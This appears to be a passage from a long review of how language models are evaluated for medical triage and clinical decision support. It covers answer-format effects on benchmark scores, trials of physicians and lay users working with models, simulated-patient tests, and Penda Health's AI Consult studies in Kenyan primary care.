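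Conditional advice was common. A keyword search suggested that 60% of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and that 37% asked the patient a question. On the emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. The test scores the model's first reply as its final advice, but in an actual conversation the patient could check her glucose and report back, and the model could then change its advice.

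It is unclear whether the C answers were dangerous. One physician reviewed 23 responses, chosen to include difficult ones, and judged 20 safe. The sample included one answer to each of the two symptom-only emergency vignettes, and the physician considered C appropriate for both. The physician also disagreed with the original study's D label for the asthma patient.

The symptom-only labels look questionable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that Ramaswamy's team removed the test results from these vignettes but kept the same right answer. Someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home, so asking for a reading is sensible. The asthma label is easier to defend when the test results are included. They show raised carbon dioxide and a low peak flow, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as signs of impending respiratory failure. With the original template,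 the six models chose D 12 times out of 12 for the asthma vignette with test results.

An answer that recommends emergency care only under certain conditions should not always count as emergency advice. A frightened patient may stop reading at "get seen today" and book an appointment for the evening. Testing the model alone cannot show whether people follow the rest of such an answer.

Another reason not to attribute the whole difference to the judges is that the researchers asked for prose and for a letter separately, rather than scoring one piece of advice in two ways. The request for a letter may therefore have changed the model's decision as well as the scoring. The researchers call the advice "identical" in one passage but acknowledge this problem in their discussion of limitations. In the patient-style messages that required a letter, they also told the model to give no explanation,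 so it is impossible to check what the model would have said.

The original template asked ChatGPT Health for an explanation as well as a letter, and the two generally agreed in the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues published. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient that the flare needed "prompt medical reassessment" and told the patient with ketoacidosis to get a medical evaluation soon, and it chose C for both. In these responses, the forced letter did not hide advice to go to the emergency department, though the model might have written something else without the template.

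### Where the difference appears inside a model

Researchers can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial models, but they can with models released for download. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used three of these in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* to ask whether the answer format changes how a model processes the case or how it gets from the case to an answer. The models were two versions of Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion and 12 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (8 billion), all much smaller than the leading commercial models.

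Accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other two when they answered in free text instead of with a letter. On the 60 vignettes with patient-style wording, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 55.0% when it had to answer with a letter to 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma model's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's fell by 6.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

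The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. They measured how often the classifier ranked a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats when it used activity recorded while the models processed the case. The models' internal activity therefore contained information closely related to urgency, even in cases where they then chose the wrong level.

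The similarity between the formats is less informative than it sounds, because the instructions about the answer came after the case. These models process text from left to right, so those instructions could not have affected the models' activity as they processed the case.

The classifier detected urgency less well just before the models began to answer. When they had to choose a letter, its score fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen. When they were about to answer in free text, it fell to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49. Because the score fell by similar amounts in both formats, the drop can't by itself explain why the answers differ.

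Better evidence comes from which internal features were active when the models were about to choose a letter. The features that the researchers had identified as medical were inactive. In the Gemma models, most of the measured influence on the choice came from features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions. The 20 most active features were almost entirely different from those in the free-text condition.

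This fits the idea that the format mainly affects the step from case to answer, but does not prove it. When the researchers altered features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

The order of the answer options explains much of the smaller Gemma model's poor score. The researchers tried all 24 ways of assigning the four options to the letters A to D. The model's accuracy was 55.0% in the original arrangement and averaged 69.8% across the other 23, close to its free-text result. In the original arrangement, it missed 14 cases that it got right in free text. In all 14, it chose seeing a doctor within weeks when the right answer was within 24 to 48 hours. Reordering the options could therefore remove much of the under-triage. The other two models' accuracy changed by less than three points, so option order does not explain the effect of format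 on them.

Conditional advice explained little of the difference in these smaller models. The judges could mark an answer as deferred if it did not commit to a level. Both judges did so for four of the larger Gemma model's 60 answers, two of Qwen's and none of the smaller Gemma model's. The larger Gemma model's four deferred answers already counted as correct on the four-letter scale, so they could not have lowered its free-text score.

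### Higher scores from listed options

Forced choice can also make a model look more competent than it is, because the right answer is always among the options and badly written wrong options can give it away. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Griot and colleagues in which language models used superficial cues to answer multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine better than physicians did. Nobody could have learned the medicine, so a high score was evidence of skill at multiple-choice tests.

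Confident errors jumped when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option, which also suggests that measured safety depends on the format of the test. A doctor who asks about a patient with chest pain doesn't normally supply a list that is certain to contain the diagnosis.

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 39 benchmarks in which models scored 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests of clinical practice. They describe this as a gap of 39 to 45 points, which is measured from the lowest practice score. Measured from the highest, the gap is 15 to 21 points. The practice tests also involve different and probably harder tasks, so the answer format can account for only part of the gap.

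Careful question writing can reduce the problem. For *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 16,072 five-option questions from real discharge summaries with identifying details removed. They chose multiple choice because a program can grade it cheaply and consistently. To make guessing harder, they encouraged wrong options that named the same drugs and diagnoses as the right one but misstated how they were related, so a model gained little by choosing whichever option contained words from the record. A physician or nurse reviewed every question.

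In a multiple-choice test by Kim and colleagues, half of the questions asked which parts of the record supported the previous answer, and the 24 models did worse on these than on the clinical content. The questions came in series, like a doctor's follow-up questions, and mistakes carried over from one to the next. A good score on an existing test with isolated questions did not reliably predict a good score on a series. Multiple choice can thus be demanding, but the results may still not predict how a model performs in a conversation.

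### Rankings and error rates

A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one makes fewer errors. To decide whether either is safe enough to use, it needs to know the error rate itself. A test can rank the models correctly and still get their error rates badly wrong.

Two recent benchmarks show this with a change in the scoring rule. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions from patients with respiratory problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people. In both, the researchers scored triage advice first against a single right level and then with other acceptable levels included:

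| Topic | Model | Exact level only | Exact or acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Respiratory | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Respiratory | Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Depression | ChatGPT | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Depression | Gemini | 56.7% | 72.2% |
| Depression | Doubao | 47.8% | 61.1% |

The models rank in the same order under both rules, and their scores are almost perfectly correlated. Yet the share of ChatGPT-5.5's respiratory answers that count as wrong falls by half, from 22.7% under one rule to 11.3% under the other. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of shift in the level of scores. If one format lowered every model's score by exactly ten points, the correlation between the two formats would still be 1.

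A high correlation between multiple-choice and free-text scores would be a good reason to use the cheaper multiple-choice format to compare models, but it would not justify using the multiple-choice error rate to estimate how often free-text advice is wrong.

Changing the answer format may change how models rank as well as how they score. In the replication's 17-case study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last of five models with the exam-style template, at 56.5%, and third with natural messages and free-text answers, at 71.2%. The larger Gemma model beat the smaller one by almost 27 points when both had to answer patient-style messages by choosing a letter, but they tied when they answered in free text.

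A forced choice is the more realistic test for software that returns only a category, such as an urgency level that a triage nurse confirms in a field of the patient's record. For the 71-year-old woman with chest pain, the test should mainly check whether the software selects the right level. If the nurse reads a paragraph instead, the test has to cover the paragraph, including the conditions attached to its advice and whether the nurse would notice them.

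The hidden instructions that a hospital gives a model are also part of the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a longer instruction before the patient-style messages, telling the model to reason as an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant chose the right triage level for 90.0% of the vignettes, the highest score in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 66.7%. With another hospital's instructions, the two models' scores might be much closer.

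None of the triage formats in the ChatGPT Health dispute let the model ask a question and receive an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test that allows this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. They propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks about the glucose reading gets the same number, and scoring only the final recommendation.

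## Does a model's score on its own predict how well a person will do with it?

A triage test leaves out the person who chooses what to type and what to do with the reply, even if the test lets the model ask questions. Several trials have compared people using a model with the same model working alone. In the best known of them, the model alone did better than doctors working without it, but doctors who used it did almost no better than those who didn't.

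### Two trials with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran that trial in late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

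Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%. This figure comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians is 2 to 30 points. The lead is probably real, but it could be much smaller than it looks.

The model also had better prompts when it worked alone. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and included the whole case with the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before. Poor prompting may explain part of the gap, as may doctors' attachment to their first idea or their rejection of good suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate*,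 the preprint of Everett and colleagues' workflow trial, started from the prompting problem, and physicians in that trial improved when they pasted in the whole case.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports the same group's next trial, which covered management decisions, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. The 92 physicians received each case in stages and could not revise earlier answers.

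| | Diagnosis trial (median scores) | Management trial (mean scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted gain from access, in points (95% confidence interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Adjusted change in time per case, in seconds (95% confidence interval) | −82 (−195 to 31) | +119 (17 to 221) |

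The model's score alone would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians by much more in the diagnosis trial than in the management trial, yet access to it helped physicians more in the management trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could explain the difference.

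Graders in the management trial gave points for every reasonable item and took none away for wrong ones, so longer answers had an advantage. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), notes that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better merely by writing more. In the published version, adjusting for answer length reduced the gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). The share of answers that could cause severe harm was nearly the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) and without it (7.5%). Access to GPT-4 seems to have made the plans more complete, but there is no good evidence that it made them safer.

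Later trials are more favourable to assisted clinicians. Bokov and colleagues cite meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and unpublished negative results may have inflated it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model chose the right diagnosis, and no student without one did.

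A newer model doesn't necessarily close the gap between assisted and model-alone scores. In the kidney trial described earlier, clinicians with GPT-5 gained only about half of what they could have gained by always accepting its answer. Better answers to written cases also don't guarantee better outcomes for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, found no significant difference in treatment failure.

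### The Oxford study of lay users

The largest experiment on this question tested members of the public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

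Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

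The 60-point gap in naming conditions may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that names five has more chances to get one right. For the level of care, which had only one right answer, the gap was about 12 points, because the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases.

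Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This explanation fits the results for naming conditions well, but it is less convincing for choosing the level of care, which the models often got wrong even without a user involved.

### Where the right answer gets lost

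Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the losses occurred:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the score dropped about 26 points because some conversations contained no right suggestion for the user to accept. It dropped at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

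Part of the first loss came from what users left out. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor should leave out less, because she knows which symptoms matter, but she can't include a fact she doesn't know, such as the sildenafil in the chest-pain example.

The way people asked also mattered. Some asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which steered the model towards one explanation. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the scenario. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

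This problem probably affects clinicians too, since some of the trainee doctors interviewed in Germany asked leading questions when they wanted a model to confirm their view. Newer models may be less sensitive to small changes in wording, but the study can't show this because its data are from August to October 2024.

Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if users had picked from the suggestions at random.

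This result is least likely to apply to doctors, who can compare each suggestion with their own knowledge and examine the patient. But the radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses usually followed it even when its first choice was wrong.

Finally, a user may doubt a right answer or accept a wrong one for a poor reason. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestion was right, a more sensible check than judging its tone. Clinicians also misjudge what to believe. In the CORA study, physicians rejected more than a third of the corrections they needed.

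We should not assume that the losses would be the same size for clinicians. Lay users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, while the physicians in the first GPT-4 trial scored about the same with and without the model. The lay participants also weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each. Someone who really had a frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or might be too distressed to.

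### Tests with simulated patients

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often have a second language model play the patient. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe one such test, CRAFT-MD, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. The patient model receives a vignette and answers questions in everyday language. The model being tested asks questions until it is ready to give a diagnosis. A third model grades the diagnosis, and medical experts check a sample of the conversations.

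According to Harvard Medical School, the system can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. The same work with human patients and graders would take about 1,150 hours.

Johri and colleagues used 2,000 vignettes, most of them from medical licensing exams. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis:

| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
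|---|---|---|
| The complete written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

When GPT-4 had no answer options, asking follow-up questions doubled its accuracy, but it was still little more than half as accurate as it was with the written case.

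Johri and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had trouble combining facts scattered through a conversation, so they gathered everything the patient had revealed into a single paragraph. This recovered about four of the 19 points lost with four answer options and less than one of the 22 lost without options, so most of the loss must have another cause. GPT-4 may have failed to ask for important facts, or the patient's everyday wording may have removed useful clues. For example, an exam question might describe a rash with the exact term that identifies the disease, while a patient says it is red and itchy.

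The licensing-exam questions are also public, so some may be in a model's training data, which would help the model with the written cases but not in a conversation. The researchers found no sign of this overlap for GPT-4, but their method can miss it. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop in accuracy when the framework was applied to neurosurgery board questions.

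CRAFT-MD tests whether a model can take a patient's history, but not whether a real person would describe the symptoms well or follow the advice. The Oxford team compared simulated users with real ones by repeating its experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. GPT-4o received a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real users did. They were also much too consistent, because the same model with the same instructions played every user. Each of the ten scenarios ran ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated users chose the right level of care either every time or never. The instructions required simple language and no invented symptoms, but they did not make the model forget a symptom, ask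 a leading question or distrust a good suggestion.

A simulation could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that real people find hardest. For naming conditions, the simulated users' score for a scenario had practically no relationship to the real users' score. For the level of care, a 30-point higher simulated score went with a real score only six to ten points higher, depending on the model. Those simulated level-of-care scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so even a perfect ranking of the scenarios could have produced a weak slope. Still, neither set of simulated scores would have given a developer a good idea of how often real users failed.

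The experiment tested only one way of simulating users. A more varied set of simulated people might better predict how real people do with a model, but researchers would need results from real users to check. Until then, simulated patients are useful for finding models that take a poor history, but a good score with them is weak evidence that people will use the model well.

### The case for letting models act alone

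If GPT-4 scores 92% alone and 76% when a doctor uses it, perhaps it should work without the doctor. The published management trial describes potential for models to work alone in certain clinical situations. The argument has some force, because human review can make the final decision worse when a doctor rejects good advice.

However, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in the vignettes. Clinicians had also questioned and examined the patients and chosen which tests to order. The model's 92% depends on this work, but the physicians' scores in the trial did not reflect their ability to do it.

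A model working alone would have to gather the facts of the case itself. On questions without answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell by almost half when it had to question a simulated patient, even though the patient was cooperative. Without a doctor, the patient would also be the one using the model. In the Oxford study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with lay people, compared with 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. The lay people often failed to use the right suggestion when they got it.

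Newer models may ask better questions, but recent evidence suggests a gap remains. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, trainees averaged 27 points higher than the strongest medically specialised model, and experts 37 points higher. In subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but lower for interviewing. A simulated consultation has the limits described above, and a general-purpose model might have done better than the specialised one. Still, the ratings suggest that models are better at reasoning from facts than at obtaining them.

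The case for letting a model act alone is strongest where it needs no further facts, such as a second review of a record that is already complete. Even there, the GPT-4 trials don't settle whether it should, because clinicians edited the cases before the model or the physicians saw them. A fair comparison would give both the same unedited record, with its duplicated notes and missing correspondence.

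## What happened when these systems were used on real patients?

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model tool called AI Consult during ordinary visits. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice. Three large studies have evaluated the tool, covering two quite different versions.

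### A button and several paragraphs of advice

In the first version, from February 2024, the clinician clicked a button in the patient record and chose one of four kinds of feedback. The fullest gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, gaps in the history, tests and treatment.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda began with its own safety check. Penda's quality team took 100 random cases and scored the answers from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to score, and the other 99 answers all scored 3 or higher.

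A larger review was less reassuring. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 answers (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

If 7.8% of the answers in Penda's own sample had been harmful by the panel's standard, the chance of finding none among 99 would have been less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the answers changed between checks. A single overall score can let a mostly good answer pass, whereas the panel answered a separate question about harm. The panel's 7.8% also included minor concerns. It had major concerns about 37 answers (2.5%), and at that rate a sample of 99 would contain none about one time in twelve.

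Some of the hallucinations came from local writing habits. Clinicians at Penda use "FGC" for "fair general condition", but the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". Misread abbreviations and drug names accounted for 14 of the 50 hallucinations. In another eight, the model contradicted the notes, for example by stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. In eight more, it misread measurements. For example, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Test vignettes would be unlikely to reveal such errors, because their writers normally spell out terms and supply readings that can be interpreted by textbook standards.

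The panel rated 23% of the notes as totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement. In 37% of the notes, it found a safety concern that was present before the clinician asked for advice, most often an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis. These concerns appeared in 14% of the high-quality notes and 63% of the totally inadequate ones, so the model tended to have the least reliable information about the patients who most needed a second opinion.

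### How advice can follow guidelines and still be harmful

The same panel judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 answers (99%) aligned with local clinical guidelines. The panel judged harm separately, so an answer could align with the guidelines and still contain a harmful recommendation. Only 14 answers did not align, so at least 101 of the 115 answers with a harmful recommendation (7.8% of all answers) must have aligned with the guidelines.

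This is possible because the answers were several paragraphs long, so one might recommend the right treatment for a chest infection and also suggest an unsuitable extra drug. The overlap is also larger because the 99% includes answers that "mostly" aligned with guidelines and the 7.8% includes answers with minor concerns. An answer can also follow the guideline for the disease it discusses but fail to mention a more dangerous disease. The panel found this kind of omission in 37 of the harmful answers.

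The 7.8% figure is uncertain. One reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns, and a later audit concluded that many of the 37 were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. Agweyu and colleagues compare this with the roughly 22% of cases in which clinicians acted on advice that would have reduced an existing risk. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful than helpful advice.

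The comparison is not like for like. When the model endorses an error already in the notes, the clinician follows its advice by doing nothing, whereas she usually has to change her plan to benefit from good advice. Clinicians made no change in response to the model in 62% of the visits, which would by itself preserve endorsed errors and waste good suggestions.

The advice at least partly reduced a risk in 118 visits, and harmful advice appeared in the final record of 67. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off overall.

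### Alerts while the clinician types

Penda complained mainly that clinicians often didn't use the first version or ignored its correct advice. In January 2025 it introduced a version that runs without a click. The software sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. For a serious concern, a red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

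Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After launch, the number of simultaneous requests slowed the responses, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time under three seconds.

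Korom and colleagues studied this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

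In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

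Even with the tool, the raters found a meaningful error in about half of the treatment plans. Care may have been poor, or the raters may have been strict. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than expected by chance, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The colour of the final alert did carry information about errors:

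| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Raters judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. Some of these may be differences of opinion, but a clinician who reads the tick as approval could miss the real errors.

The software's effect is also hard to separate from that of the coaching that came with it. During the first month, clinicians had training on the tool but no continuing encouragement to use it, and Penda was still adjusting the software. The reductions in that month were only 6% for diagnostic errors and 4% for treatment errors, and either could have been chance. Penda then appointed an enthusiast in each clinic, coached individuals, and told clinicians with access how their share of visits with an unresolved red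 alert compared with their colleagues'. This share fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for clinicians without access. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software, coaching and feedback, and another hospital might benefit less from the software alone.

The ratings may also partly reflect better record-keeping. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters at the end of the study compared with 490. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write it down would look careless to a rater who saw only the notes. Korom and colleagues include staff from Penda and from OpenAI, which funded the study and selected the raters. Both facts were good reasons for an independent trial, though neither makes the result wrong.

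Patients reported little difference. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients look for care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the drugs they wanted.

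### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial that followed, in which 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics worked with or without the alerts from April to July 2025. The researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who used the tool for one patient might apply what she learned to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis.

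The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then decided which events counted as treatment failure.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
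|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

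The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. The odds ratio is the odds with AI Consult divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. The first row is puzzling because the raw failure rate is slightly higher with the tool, giving an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio is below 1.

The likely cause is that the two groups saw patients in different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients fail treatment more often at some clinics, perhaps because they are sicker, the raw totals partly compare clinics instead of tools. An invented example shows how far this can go:

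| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 fail (3.0%) | 8 of 200 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 fails (0.5%) | 8 of 800 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 fail (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 fail (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so the adjusted result is the fairer comparison. Fourteen of the 16 separate clinic estimates favoured the tool, which is consistent with this explanation, though each estimate was very imprecise. But the explanation is inferred from the patient numbers, and the trial did not test it.

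The adjusted result still doesn't establish a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. They describe the tool as safe, but the interval for death or hospital admission ranges from a large reduction in the odds to nearly double. They acknowledge that the trial could not detect rare harms. One estimate they commissioned was that finding modest differences in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

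The notes improved with the tool. When reviewers assessed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic decisions for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The clearest change in what patients received was lower spending on antibiotics, which fell by an average of $0.15 per patient. That is more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, not counting the software's other costs.

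Better notes could still lead to better health over a period longer than 14 days. But AI Consult lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer who rates a plan highly may be rating the model's wording. The plan may still be right, but a high rating is weak evidence that the clinician examined, diagnosed or treated the patient differently.

### Correct alerts that clinicians ignored

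The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Most of the 716 unjustified decisions were probably failures to use good advice. Only 42 alerts were unsafe to any degree, so accepting unsafe advice can explain at most 42 of these decisions. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so at least 521 of the decisions involved ignoring some or all of the advice. Ignoring good advice is nearly the reverse of automation bias, and experiments with planted errors couldn't have shown how common it is.

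However, the reviewers may have judged the clinicians too harshly. A clinician may know that the patient can't afford a test, or that the problem the alert flagged has an explanation she hasn't recorded. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the 2025 study. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

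Nobody has compared the two versions directly, so the drop in harmful advice from 7.8% to 4.2% can't be credited to the redesign. The first figure covers all the answers from one kind of request, and the second covers only red alerts. Different physicians produced the two figures, using different scales. Penda had also added local guidelines to the model's instructions, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o. For the same reasons, the studies can't show how much of the improvement in notes came from replacing the button with automatic alerts.

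A system that waits for the clinician to ask can also fall out of use. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, which combines several language models, in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. The pilot belongs to the first stage of DECIDE-AI, a framework for early clinical studies of AI. The paper reports that the hospital integrated the software safely, but clinicians used it steadily less over the four weeks.

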